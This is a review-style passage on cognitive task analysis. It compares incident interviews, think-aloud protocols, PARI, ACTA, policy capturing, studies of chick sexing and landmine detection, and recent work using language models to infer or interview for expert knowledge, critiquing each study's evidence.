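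Comparing experts with beginners should be a stronger test, since cues that make up expertise should come up less often in beginners' accounts. Militello was surprised to find few differences in strategy between her two groups. She suggests that the less experienced nurses weren't inexperienced enough, and that two years may be enough to learn the skill. She may well be right, and with only five nurses in that group, a modest difference would have been easy to miss. Another possible explanation is that the interviews collect what any trained nurse would say about the disease, however well she detects it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Interviewing nurses in their first months would help, as would testing how early each nurse spots the disease.

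### Objections to relying on remembered incidents

People rebuild memories when they recall them, so an officer's account of a fire last year will include some things inferred since. Klein and MacGregor accept that vividness and recency affect what people remember. They also cite evidence that people given a framework to jog their memory tend to overestimate how complete the framework is, which is a problem for any interview with set questions. They defend the method by arguing that these incidents are vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and that people have thought about and discussed them since.

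Discussing an incident can also distort the account, because a story that someone has told many times at the fire station may have changed to make it a better story. Asking for the account again after three and five months tests whether it is stable, but a well-rehearsed story will be stable whether or not it is true. Outside records, such as dispatch logs or a baby's chart, are a better check where they exist. A chart can confirm that the baby's abdomen was swollen at four o'clock, but not that the nurse noticed the swelling and thought it mattered.

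Hindsight can also distort what experts remember. A nurse who knows that the baby turned out to have enterocolitis may remember a slight swelling as a warning, even though she thought nothing of it at the time. CDM has some protection against this. Under the fire officers' guide, interviewers were to mark any fact that was unknown when it occurred and note when the officer learned it, which makes it harder to read later knowledge into an earlier decision. Militello's requests for false alarms and missed cases also help, because a sign that nurses remember from false alarms too is a weak one. Neither precaution removes the problem, because the expert still knows how each incident ended.

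The incidents are also deliberately unrepresentative. Klein and MacGregor reply that expertise only becomes visible when something stretches it, and that ordinary task analysis can cover the routine work. That is a fair answer if the aim is to discover what experts can notice, but it doesn't help determine how much weight a cue deserves. To know how often a swollen abdomen means disease, you also have to count the babies whose abdomens swelled a little and were fine the next day, and nobody gives a two-hour interview about those. CDM is good for identifying which signs to look for, but measuring how often they mean disease would require going through the charts of every baby on the ward, well or ill.

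These interviews also require a skilled interviewer, who has to know the questions well enough to judge when to ask them and when to keep quiet. Learning this could take a long apprenticeship, so Militello helped design the shorter ACTA interviews for people without that training.

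## Questioning experts on set problems

An expert recalling a past incident already knows how it ended. If the analyst sets a new problem and asks questions while the expert works on it, hindsight can't distort the answers. Several experts and beginners can also attempt the same problem, which makes it easier to see what the experts do differently.

### Thinking aloud

The simplest approach is to give the expert a problem and record a think-aloud protocol, which is whatever the expert says while working on it. In the usual instruction, which comes from Ericsson and Simon, the analyst asks the expert to say everything that comes to mind, from first seeing the problem until reaching an answer, as if alone in the room. The expert should not plan what to say or try to explain it. Experts practise first on a small problem, such as multiplying 24 by 34 in their heads. If they fall silent, the analyst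 says only "keep talking", because asking "What are you thinking about?" can lead them to describe their thoughts.

The analyst then transcribes the recording, divides it into segments, usually clauses or short sentences that each express one idea, and gives each segment a code. In a fault-finding task, "the gauge reads zero" might be coded as an observation and "so the pump has no power" as an inference. People word the same thought very differently, so this material needs a second coder too.

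Coding an interview can lose useful material. Hall and colleagues reprint part of an interview about chemical spills in which the expert says that colour sometimes identifies a substance but isn't reliable, because dyes are so common. The programmers turned the interview into rules about surface film, solubility and smell. One rule gives a certainty of 0.9 that an oily spill is petrol if it smells of petrol. The rules left out the warning about colour and the reason for it. Students apparently need such reasons, even though a computer can work without them. When medical students used GUIDON, a program meant to teach them the rules of a diagnostic system called MYCIN, they found the rules hard to understand and remember.

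Fox, Ericsson and Best found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which is indistinguishable from zero, but people who thought aloud generally took longer. The delay is acceptable when diagnosing a fault on paper but not when treating a bleeding patient.

In that situation the expert can talk afterwards. White, Braund and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, had four doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while they led trauma teams in ten real cases. Within a week, each doctor watched the video, which showed where he had been looking, and said what he had been thinking. The doctors described checking on tasks they had delegated and planning for things that might go wrong. All four said the method revealed thinking they had been unaware of. But the researchers did not compare it with an interview without the video, and the method again relies on memory.

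### How PARI works

In PARI, one Air Force expert finds a fault that another has set. Suitable experts are rare. Hall and colleagues usually wanted six to eight but found only one or two in a typical group of 25 to 30 technicians, so they might have to visit two or three bases. These experts had eight to ten years' experience on average and still repaired equipment themselves.

The experts list the malfunctions that can occur and group those that take similar knowledge to solve. Each expert then designs problems for some of the groups, avoiding any that a quick fix would solve. The designer works through each problem before anyone else sees it, to be ready for whatever another expert might try.

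A second expert, the solver, doesn't know the cause and then receives a short statement of the symptoms. The exercise is verbal. The solver says what to do next, and the designer describes what the equipment would show. The designer also objects if the solver proposes something nobody would do in a real workshop. Keeping the cause secret matters because experts who know it consider far fewer possibilities.

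At each step the analyst asks what the solver would do (the action) and why (the precursor). The designer gives the result, and the analyst asks the solver what it means (the interpretation). The solver also sketches the parts of the equipment involved.

In one of the recorded problems, a technician has connected an electronic unit from a jet to a test station through a cable and adapter. A test fails on the small resistor that identifies the unit. The cause is a pushed-in pin inside the test station. The table gives five of the nine steps that an expert called R.K. took to find it. In the other four, R.K. consulted manuals three times and took one baseline measurement.

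| Precursor | Action | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See whether the resistor is good. | Disconnect the unit and measure the resistance between two of its pins. | 1.55 megohms. | The unit is fine. The fault is in the adapter, the cable or the test station. |
| Check the circuits inside the adapter. | Run the adapter's functional check. | All voltage tests pass and all resistance tests fail. | The fault is in the test station, because no part of the adapter or cable is common to all the resistance tests. |
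| Make sure the station's meter works, since it makes all the resistance measurements. | Run the meter's own test. | Voltage is fine. Resistance fails. | The fault is in the meter or the cards that connect and control it. |
| Look for a break in the lines through the card that connects the meter. | Measure from the access panel to the back of the card. | 1 kilohm through each connector. | The card's relays are closing as they should. |
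| Check the lines from the card back to the meter. | Disconnect the cable to measure them. | The central pin of a connector is pushed in. | Problem solved. |

A novice working on the same problem also checked the adapter and got the same result, but concluded that the adapter or cable was faulty. R.K. knew that the resistance tests measure one wire after another, and that many wires are unlikely to break at once. The two technicians differ here in the fourth column, which a list of actions would leave out.

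After the expert solves the problem, the analyst goes through the solution with them five more times. Hall and colleagues call these passes rehashes. In the first, the analyst checks the record and asks what the expert needed to know at each step. In the second, the analyst asks what other results were possible and what they would have meant. In the third and fourth, the analyst asks what else the expert could have done, or which other part of the equipment could have been the target, and has the expert rate each alternative against the original choice. In the last, the expert groups the actions, which shows the overall plan.

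R.K. said that replacing the resistor at the start would have been much worse than measuring it, because replacement takes time and a technician should first confirm that the part is bad. He also said that checking the adapter before the resistor would have been much better. Without the rehash, a course designer might have taught his original order as the best one.

Beginners attempt the same problems, but the analyst asks them only for the first two rehashes because they usually can't think of alternatives. If a beginner gets stuck, the designer first reviews the steps so far, then suggests what to investigate, then suggests how to investigate it, and finally explains the result. How much help a beginner needs gives some idea of what they have yet to learn.

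PARI only partly fits Hall and colleagues' description of it as a form of thinking aloud that avoids asking people to reconstruct their reasons afterwards. The rehashes come afterwards, and asking "why?" at every step goes well beyond "keep talking". Since explaining tends to improve performance, an expert may be more systematic in a PARI interview than on a busy morning. This would be a serious problem for a study of how technicians normally think, but it matters less to a course designer, who may be happy to teach the more systematic version if the reasons are correct.

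The four headings could also make haphazard work look logical, though novices' answers suggest that the headings don't always have this effect. When asked why they wanted to replace a part, novices tended to say that they were following the computerised test's instructions, a precursor that contains no hypothesis.

PARI suits fault-finding because the work divides into steps with clear results. It is harder to apply to a fire, which keeps changing even when the commander does nothing. The Air Force also built training from PARI-style analyses, including a computer tutor called Sherlock.

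### The three ACTA interviews

The US Navy wanted a method of cognitive task analysis that its course designers could use quickly and without a background in psychology. The designers' manual recommended interviewing experts but offered little advice on how to do it. The designers relied on instructors to add "sea stories" to a course, only some of which illustrated a difficult judgment rather than just entertaining. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) developed three interviews in response, which they describe in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*.

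The task diagram gives an overview of the task. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which ones need difficult thinking. The limit of six keeps the expert from going into detail too early. The interviewer draws the steps on a whiteboard and circles the difficult ones, to concentrate on later. According to Militello, this usually takes 20 minutes or less.

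The knowledge audit takes about an hour and asks for examples of eight aspects of expertise, which the researchers took from earlier studies of experts and novices:

- Past and future: when did you work out how a situation had arisen, or where it was heading?
- The big picture: how can you tell that a novice doesn't have it?
- Noticing: what have you spotted that a novice would miss?
- Job smarts: what tricks of the trade do you use?
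- Improvising: when did you see that the standard procedure wouldn't work, or that something else would work better?
- Self-monitoring: when did you notice your own performance slipping and adjust?
- Anomalies: when did something odd happen, or something expected fail to happen?
- Equipment: when would your equipment have misled you?

For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find the situation hard. One fire commander described searching a burning building for people he couldn't see. He and his partner would stop, hold their breath and listen, because a nervous novice can mistake their own breathing for a victim's. When the interviewer asked about past and future, he described an explosion in a row of offices. Novices learn to start at the source of an explosion and work outwards, but he would search where people were most likely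 to be.

These are still memories, but short ones, so the interviewer doesn't have to find one rich incident and reconstruct it as in CDM. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a set problem, a challenging scenario that can be a page of text, and then lists the main events and decisions. The interviewer asks the same questions about each. Militello and colleagues give an example from a fire commander, shortened here.

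| Event | Actions | Assessment | Critical cues | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the fire | Account for residents by name. Ask neighbours, but check for yourself. | It is a cold night, and the people who got out need shelter. | The time and temperature, poor building materials, an attic shared by the whole building. | Losing track of people and searching for someone who isn't there. |
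| First attack on the fire | Watch for signs of collapse. If they appear, get everyone out and fight the fire from outside. | The construction is faulty and the building may collapse. | Cracking walls, groaning floors, girders that click and pop. | Ventilating the attic, which draws the fire upwards and spreads it. |

An earlier version also asked about alternative interpretations and actions. The developers dropped this question because new interviewers confused the answers with likely errors. Dropping it made the interview easier but removed the question most likely to show that an expert had compared options.

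Finally, the course designer combines the interviews in one table that lists each difficult part of the job, why it is difficult, what people get wrong, and which cues and strategies help. Militello and colleagues recommend interviewing three to five experts, because the combined table also shows where the experts disagree.

### What the ACTA evaluation found

To test the interviews, Militello and colleagues recruited 23 psychology graduate students who had never done a CTA. Twelve studied firefighters and 11 studied naval electronic warfare technicians, who identify threats from the signals they give off. Eleven of the students, six in the firefighting group and five in the electronic warfare group, learned ACTA in a six-hour workshop. The other 12 interviewed experts in whatever way they thought best.

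All the students first attended a two-hour introduction to CTA. Each then led one interview and watched another. In a four-hour session afterwards, they filled in the combined table, wrote at least ten learning objectives and revised part of a training manual. Raters who didn't know which students had learned ACTA judged the results. The figures below are for the 11 who had learned it.

| | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
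|---|---|---|
| Table items that concerned thinking, not just facts or actions | 92% | 94% |
| Table content that only experienced people would know | 95% | 90% |
| Learning objectives rated accurate | 92% | 54% |
| Learning objectives rated at least somewhat important | 95% | 83% |
| Manual changes rated accurate | 89% | 65% |
| Manual changes rated at least somewhat important | 70% | 93% |

After two interviews, beginners can produce material that experts mostly approve of, at least about firefighting. The accuracy figures for electronic warfare are poor. Militello and colleagues attribute this to the technical language, and say the raters often knew what a student must have meant. That reasonably excuses the students, but a trainee reading the manual would not know what they had meant.

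The ratings of importance are also less reliable than they look, because the 93 per cent in the table is one instructor's opinion. Two electronic warfare instructors agreed on the importance of only 34 per cent of the manual changes, partly because they had served on different types of ship. The researchers then used the ratings of the one with more sea experience.

The comparison between the two groups of students is more damaging to ACTA. Militello and colleagues were surprised to find few differences. Students who had learned ACTA felt more confident about leading an interview, with an average self-rating of 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the others, but experts rated both groups' material highly. The groups were small and varied a lot, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The other students had also learned to fill in the combined table, and some may have used its headings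 as interview questions. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the six-hour workshop improved the material. Two hours on what to look for, plus a well-designed table, may provide most of the benefit.

The abstract of Militello and Hutton's 1998 paper, *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, describes the training materials as accurate and important but omits this comparison.

It is also unclear whether different people using ACTA would find the same things. The researchers tried to count how many items the students' tables had in common, but gave up because the students had worded them so differently. An informal look suggested that most students had not identified the same difficulties. Each student had heard only two experts and knew little about the job, so professional course designers might well do better.

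The study did not test the material on trainees. Instructors can judge whether a learning objective is correct and worth teaching, but not whether a course built around it would produce better firefighters. The fire instructors could not agree on whether typical courses already covered the objectives, so the researchers dropped that question. Some of the material may therefore have been accurate and important but already taught.

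### Choosing between the methods

Militello and colleagues suspect that ACTA produces less complete information than PARI and more superficial information than CDM, though they did not measure the difference. ACTA's main advantage is that it saves time. Their evaluation allowed three hours for each interview. A CDM interview can take two hours on a single incident. PARI takes far longer, because each expert designs problems, solves other people's and reviews every solution. Thinking aloud takes the expert little longer than the task itself, but the analyst then has to transcribe and code everything.

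A set problem can also include a rare fault that none of the experts has met, whereas CDM depends on incidents they have experienced. PARI deliberately leaves out easy faults, so it won't produce a complete account of a technician's daily work. To study routine work, an analyst can ask an expert to think aloud during an ordinary job, though a highly practised expert may say very little.

Thinking aloud needs the least skill during the session but a good deal afterwards. PARI's fixed questions allow people who aren't psychologists to use it, although they still have to learn enough about the equipment to follow the answers. ACTA's questions are simple too, but the interviewer must recognise when an answer is worth pursuing. In the workshops, some people picked this up quickly and others needed a lot of individual help. ACTA is probably good enough for revising an ordinary course on a deadline.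 PARI's cost is easier to justify when faults are expensive and technicians will keep meeting new ones.

Set problems are least useful for finding new cues. Militello and colleagues were surprised that realism mattered little in the simulation interview, as long as the scenario was challenging. Realism may matter little for studying decisions, but whoever writes a scenario decides what the expert can notice in it. A written case about a premature baby would include only the signs its author already knew, so it could hardly have revealed the 25 cues that the neonatal nurses described but that were missing from the literature.

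## Recovering cues from what experts do

A nurse can usually say which of two babies worries her more, even when she can't say why. An analyst can collect many such judgments, record the features of each case and work out which features predict the judgments. The analyst then states the pattern as a rule and gives it to novices, to see whether they start to judge as the expert does. This method avoids most of the dispute about verbal reports because the expert never has to explain anything.

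### A regression on one expert's judgments

The simplest formal version is a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one number from several others. Psychologists call it policy capturing when they use it to predict a person's judgments. In an invented example, a nurse reads eight short descriptions of premature babies and rates her worry about each from 0 to 10. The descriptions cover every combination of three signs: a swollen abdomen, pauses in breathing and hidden blood in the stool.

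| | No hidden blood | Hidden blood |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the other signs | 1 | 1 |
| Swelling only | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses only | 3 | 4 |
| Swelling and pauses | 8 | 8 |

Because each combination appears exactly once, the weight of a sign is the average rating with it minus the average rating without it. Babies with pauses in breathing average 5.75 and the others 1.75, so pauses get a weight of 4. Swelling gets 3 and hidden blood only 0.5. Counting each sign as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, the best formula is:

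worry = 3 × swelling + 4 × pauses + 0.5 × blood

This accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings. If the nurse had said that she pays close attention to hidden blood, the analyst would have reason to doubt it.

The formula's errors are useful too. It is too high whenever a baby has just one of swelling and pauses, and too low when a baby has both or neither. The nurse is reacting to the combination, so the analyst adds a term that counts only when both signs are present:

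worry = 0.75 + 1.5 × swelling + 2.5 × pauses + 0.5 × blood + 3 × (swelling and pauses together)

The new formula accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, and a trainee can use it without doing any arithmetic: keep watching if you see one of the two signs, and call someone if you see both. A close fit to eight ratings proves little, though. A real study needs many more cases, including some that the analyst keeps back to test the formula. (Researchers find concept vectors in neural networks in a related way, by fitting a simple rule to many examples.)

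Like a written scenario, a regression is limited to the cues the analyst thought to include. In real cases, signs of the same illness also tend to occur together. If nearly every baby with swelling also has pauses in breathing, the analyst can't tell which sign the nurse is using. The formula may predict her ratings well without resembling how she thinks, which matters more to a psychologist than to someone writing a course.

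Regression can help determine how much weight a cue deserves, which incident interviews leave open. An analyst with enough patient charts can fit a second formula that predicts which babies turned out to be ill, and compare its weights with the nurse's, so that trainees don't copy her mistakes.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible to avoid spending money on feed for birds that will never lay. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers say in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

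The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out the difference between male and female chicks from a published set of 18 photographs. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe how they found it with help from Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched and interviewed him at work, then asked him to circle the important area in each photograph. He circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers compared the beads and saw that the males' were convex and the females' were flat or concave. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it was right.

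They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. They told people to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above. A swelling that was round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male. One that was flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female. They added that males were usually larger.

To test the sheet, 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing sorted the 18 photographs, knowing that half showed males. Nobody told them how they had done. The Santa Cruz participants then read the sheet and sorted the photographs again in a different order, while the 16 participants in Buffalo sorted them again without reading it. Five professionals also sorted the photographs.

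| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet in between | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Professionals | 72% correct | |

This doesn't mean that the novices were better than professionals at the job. The photographs came from a collection meant to show rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from photographs. With a live chick, professionals can change the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bead moves, while the novices had learned nothing about handling a chick.

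The pattern of errors is better evidence than the scores. The correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. In one photograph, the angle made a female's bead look convex, and all five professionals called it a male. One would expect this mistake from people who judge by the shape of the bead, whether or not they would describe their method that way.

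The main weakness is that Biederman and Shiffrar tested the rule on the same 18 photographs they had used to find it, so it might work less well on other chicks. The novices were also grouped by university rather than at random, although their first scores were very similar. The rule didn't come from behaviour alone, because some sexers could already put part of the difference into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the five professionals could remember being shown a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked them.

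A minute's reading cannot replace years of practice. The professionals estimated that they had reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months but had needed two to six years to reach their best, which was over 99 per cent. They spent much of that time learning rare types, and the last few percentage points were worth a lot of money. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so someone with 95 per cent accuracy would owe $8 for every 1,000 birds, while someone with 99 per cent would earn $6.40. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest teaching the rare types with an album of labelled pictures, since a trainee may wait a long time to see them in a hatchery.

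### Landmine detection

In 1991 the US Army tested a new hand-held metal detector, the PSS-12. Soldiers found nearly all the mines that contained a lot of metal, but only 3 per cent of the imitation M14s, small plastic mines with hardly any metal. The psychologist James Staszewski then looked for people who could do better with the same equipment. *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (Staszewski, 1999) describes two experienced operators who found low-metal mines with considerable accuracy.

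Staszewski studied Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group, and Rockwell's protégé. Minkel's *Swept Up in Land Mines* describes how Staszewski filmed them searching for dud mines and recorded the position of the detector head, its clicks and what the two men said as they thought aloud. Army instructions were to sweep at three feet per second, but the experts moved the detector at about one foot per second and overlapped their sweeps.

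In *PETALS*, Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues describe how expert operators move the detector's head around a suspicious spot to find where the sound starts and stops. The experts remember these points and use them to picture an outline. A small mine meant for people gives a small, round outline, while a mine meant for vehicles gives a larger, roughly box-shaped one. The experts then compare the outline with others they have come across.

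An observer can measure the speed of a sweep without asking anyone, and an operator who has always gone slowly may not think to mention it. The mental picture is harder to establish from observation. The movements of the detector head suggest that the operator is tracing something, but Staszewski also had the men's own accounts.

Staszewski and Alan Davison, an Army researcher, turned these techniques into a training programme. *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (Staszewski, 2002) reports a trial with 20 soldiers who had just finished the Army's standard course. The soldiers found 57 per cent of the simulated mines, but only 16 per cent of the simulated M14s. Each soldier in one group then practised the experts' techniques for 12 to 15 hours with immediate feedback, using hockey pucks containing small metal parts as targets. Afterwards this group found 94 per cent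 of the simulated mines. Eight of the trained soldiers later searched for real mines that could no longer explode, and found 97 per cent of them, including every M14.

Staszewski's comparison with the untrained control group is harder to interpret. He writes that the trained group found three times as many mines overall, which would mean the control group found about 31 per cent. But before the training the two groups were indistinguishable and together found 57 per cent, so either the control group got much worse or the figure is wrong. His other comparison, that the trained group found more than six times as many M14s, fits the earlier scores much better.

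He also describes no equivalent practice for the control group, so some of the gain may have come from many hours of searching with feedback, whatever technique the soldiers used. A shorter version, which Army instructors taught at a base in Louisiana in 2001, provides a little evidence on this question. Soldiers searched the test lanes in the old way, took a 20- to 30-minute class, practised for a few minutes and searched the lanes again. Their detection rate rose from 17 to 75 per cent for M14s, and from about 75 to 94 per cent for the two types with more metal.

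The technique itself probably matters a good deal, since a few minutes' practice is unlikely to explain a jump of that size. But there was no control group, and some soldiers may have remembered where the mines were. Detection rates also don't measure how often the soldiers mistook harmless metal for a mine. Jayatilaka and colleagues mention that one group in Cambodia removes about a hundred harmless pieces for every mine. The Army adopted the techniques and training in 2002.

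Beginners still found the mental outline difficult. Jayatilaka and colleagues built a system that displayed the points a trainee had found, at first on a screen attached to the detector. The trainees treated the screen as one more thing to attend to, so the researchers showed the display to the instructors instead. They then put 59 civilians through a basic course. In the final exam, taken without the display, trainees whose instructors had used it made errors on 6 per cent of the tasks with clustered mines, compared with 21 per cent for the other trainees.

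### Having a language model find the pattern

In both of these cases, people had to spot the pattern. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, instead used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to look for patterns. They used online maths tutoring conversations in which a pupil in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each conversation came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert teacher had written for comparison.

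GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and inferred the decisions behind the experts' replies. It listed eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. For comparison, the researchers used a framework that an earlier team had developed through CTA interviews with four expert tutors. This framework has three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

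The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored maths, and the analysis included 456 of them. Each person saw three examples of expert replies and, except in one group, a set of steps. They then wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's score for the same mistake.

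| Guidance | People | Gap | Reduction compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | |
| Three steps from the expert interviews | 87 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations | 85 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 | 0.93 |

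Novices who used the unrestricted inferred steps scored about half a point better, relative to the experts, than those who used the steps from the interviews, a statistically significant difference. Their gap with the experts was negative, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so it doesn't show that they had caught up. The steps from the interviews alone had no statistically significant advantage over no guidance in a regression that allowed for differences between the participants.

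Nearly all of the difference between the two sets of steps was in caring, where the inferred steps scored 0.82 points higher; usefulness did not reliably differ. The inferred steps began with acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview framework, encouragement is one option among many. Experts can surely say that children need encouragement, so this is a modest piece of tacit knowledge to have recovered. A busy novice may simply find "start with praise" easier to follow than a list of options.

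Another test gives better evidence that the model had learned something specific to maths tutoring. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies itself, using either the inferred steps or general advice from two college websites on correcting students. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but the replies based on the inferred steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness.

The model that produced the steps also gave all of these scores. It rated the replies it wrote using the inferred steps about 0.7 points above the human experts' replies, so its ratings may differ from a good teacher's. As a check, the researchers had a different company's model score the replies, which gave similar results, and had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 of them. These people's rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. Usefulness is the closer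 of the two to whether a pupil learns anything, but no pupils saw the replies.

The title also overstates what the comparison shows. The interview framework has three steps with lists of options, whereas a full CTA would normally specify which cues should lead a tutor to choose one option over another. When GPT-4o had to fit its own findings into three steps, its advantage disappeared. The result may therefore reflect the framework's format more than the limits of what experts can explain. Length doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the nine steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the framework.

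A stronger model might infer more. Two Claude models from 2025 produced similar results when they wrote the replies, but Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the steps it inferred.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model could also conduct the interviews, which would save a lot of skilled labour, but the tests so far provide little evidence about whether it could draw out expertise. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, report that a model recovered all the facts about a company's data table in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials. But the employees it questioned were also language models, and they had no trouble putting what they knew into words. The trials tested whether the interviewer could find out who knew what, rather than whether it could draw out knowledge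 that experts struggle to express.

Studies with real people have mostly measured the quality of the conversation. In *LLMREI* (2025), a model interviewed people about what a piece of software should do, and about half of its questions depended closely on earlier answers. In *AInterviewer* (2026), people randomly assigned to a model wrote more in total than those assigned to a trained human interviewer, because the model composed its questions faster. The extra text may not contain more cues. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI interviewers only for short, focused, low-risk interviews with human oversight.

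Some evidence also suggests that a fluent interview can miss how a person decides. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and another model used the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.7 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones. The dilemmas were about values and had no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to nursing or fault-finding. But the interviews covered broad areas of people's lives rather than particular decisions, and a similarly general question, "How do you know?", had also failed with the neonatal nurses.

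## Turning what experts reveal into training

Raw interview transcripts make poor training material. Experts describe the same cue in different words, contradict one another, and may make their most useful remark as an aside while discussing something else. Before trainees use the material, an analyst has to label what the experts said, merge their accounts, deal with the disagreements and decide what form the lesson should take.

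### Coding the transcripts

The passages about cues, decisions and errors are usually the most important for a course. CETE's *Behavioral and Cognitive Strategies* (2019), a guide from a training centre at Ohio State University, combines these with what an ordinary task analysis records. For each step, the analyst records eight items: performance standards, tools and materials, required knowledge and skill, safety concerns, the worker's behaviour, decisions, cues and errors.

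A fixed template makes gaps easy to see. If an expert has described a decision but the space for cues is empty, the analyst knows to ask about them.

However, this template has no separate space for what a cue means. For the tanker fire, an analyst could enter the split in the tank as a cue and the chief's next action as a decision, but leave out the conclusion that connected them. Adding a column for the interpretation, which PARI also records, would preserve that conclusion.

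### Merging accounts and handling disagreement

The analyst next lines up the experts' accounts by step or decision point and works out which remarks mean the same thing. Recording how many experts mentioned each item helps the analyst see what to check. A cue that only one of six experts mentioned, for example, may be a personal habit or the study's best find, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

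A quicker way is to have the experts fill in the table together. CETE describes two or three of them working with a facilitator, who types their answers into a spreadsheet. They can clear up misunderstandings immediately, but their agreement is weaker evidence, since a junior expert may not want to contradict a senior one. Campbell and colleagues instead interviewed their trauma surgeons separately and then sent them all the merged version to correct, so at least their first answers were independent.

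Many disagreements among experts are small. *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems* (Hoffman, 2023) describes a project in which an experienced weather forecaster reviewed other forecasters' knowledge statement by statement. The reviewer accepted about 90 per cent of the statements, and the disputes were mostly about wording.

When experts really disagree, the analyst should first ask what case each had in mind. The two electronic warfare instructors who rated the ACTA materials disagreed partly because they had served on different types of ship. Both may have been right about their own ships, and if so, the course should explain which advice applies to which type. If experts disagree about the same case, records may settle it. Weather forecasting offices, for example, routinely score each forecaster's predictions against the actual weather.

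Often there are no such records. The course should then teach both views, with the reasons for each, and say that experts disagree. Averaging the views is usually a mistake because it can produce advice that no expert would give. If one surgeon would operate immediately and another would wait until morning, the average would be to operate during the night, which neither recommends.

In a Delphi study, a more formal way to look for agreement, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* based its scenarios on incident interviews but used a Delphi study of sepsis leaders to decide what the nursing curriculum should contain and how to teach it. That division seems sensible, because a panel can agree on a syllabus but is unlikely to produce the odd details that make a case realistic.

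### How many experts to ask

Chao and Salvendy (1994), in *Percentage of Procedural Knowledge Acquired as a Function of the Number of Experts*, measured how much more analysts learn by asking more experts. The last column below, added for comparison, shows the calculated amount that six experts would supply together if each left things out independently of the others.

| Type of task | One expert | Six experts combined | Six experts, if their omissions were unrelated |
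|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 41% | 87% | 96% |
| Debugging | 53% | 88% | 99% |
| Interpretation | 29% | 62% | 87% |

In diagnosis, one expert omits 59 per cent of the items. If omissions were unrelated, the chance that all six experts would omit the same item would be 0.59 to the sixth power, or about 4 per cent. The second expert would add 24 percentage points of coverage, the third 14 and the sixth only 3. Returns would therefore fall quickly even if every expert were equally good, which supports the advice to interview three to five people for an ordinary course.

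The real totals are lower than the calculated ones, especially for interpretation. If most experts supplied less than the single-expert figures, that would explain part of the gap. But experts also seem to often leave out the same things, which would make sense if practice makes the same steps automatic for everyone. In that case a seventh interview won't help much, and the analyst would learn more by watching someone work.

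Hoffman objects that asking how many experts are enough presupposes a good way to identify them. He criticises researchers who count anyone with ten years in a job as an expert, because people can become competent and then stop improving. He recommends using at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career history, professional qualifications, measured performance, whether colleagues go to the person for help, and the knowledge a CTA reveals. When electric utilities wanted to record what their retiring staff knew, they relied mainly on managers to name the people everyone went to with a particular problem.

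### Choosing between rules and cases

The finished material is usually a procedure with decision rules, a table of cues, or a set of scenarios. The accompanying table gives an example of each for the bowel disease that Militello studied in premature babies. The scenario is invented.

| Form | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure with decision rules | If the baby's girth has increased, look in the chart for a harmless explanation. If the abdomen is hard or discoloured, call the doctor at once. | The order of steps is fairly fixed and the conditions are easy to check. |
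| Table of cues | Increase in girth: an early sign, often harmless alone, more worrying alongside pauses in breathing. | Learners know what to do but notice the problem too late. |
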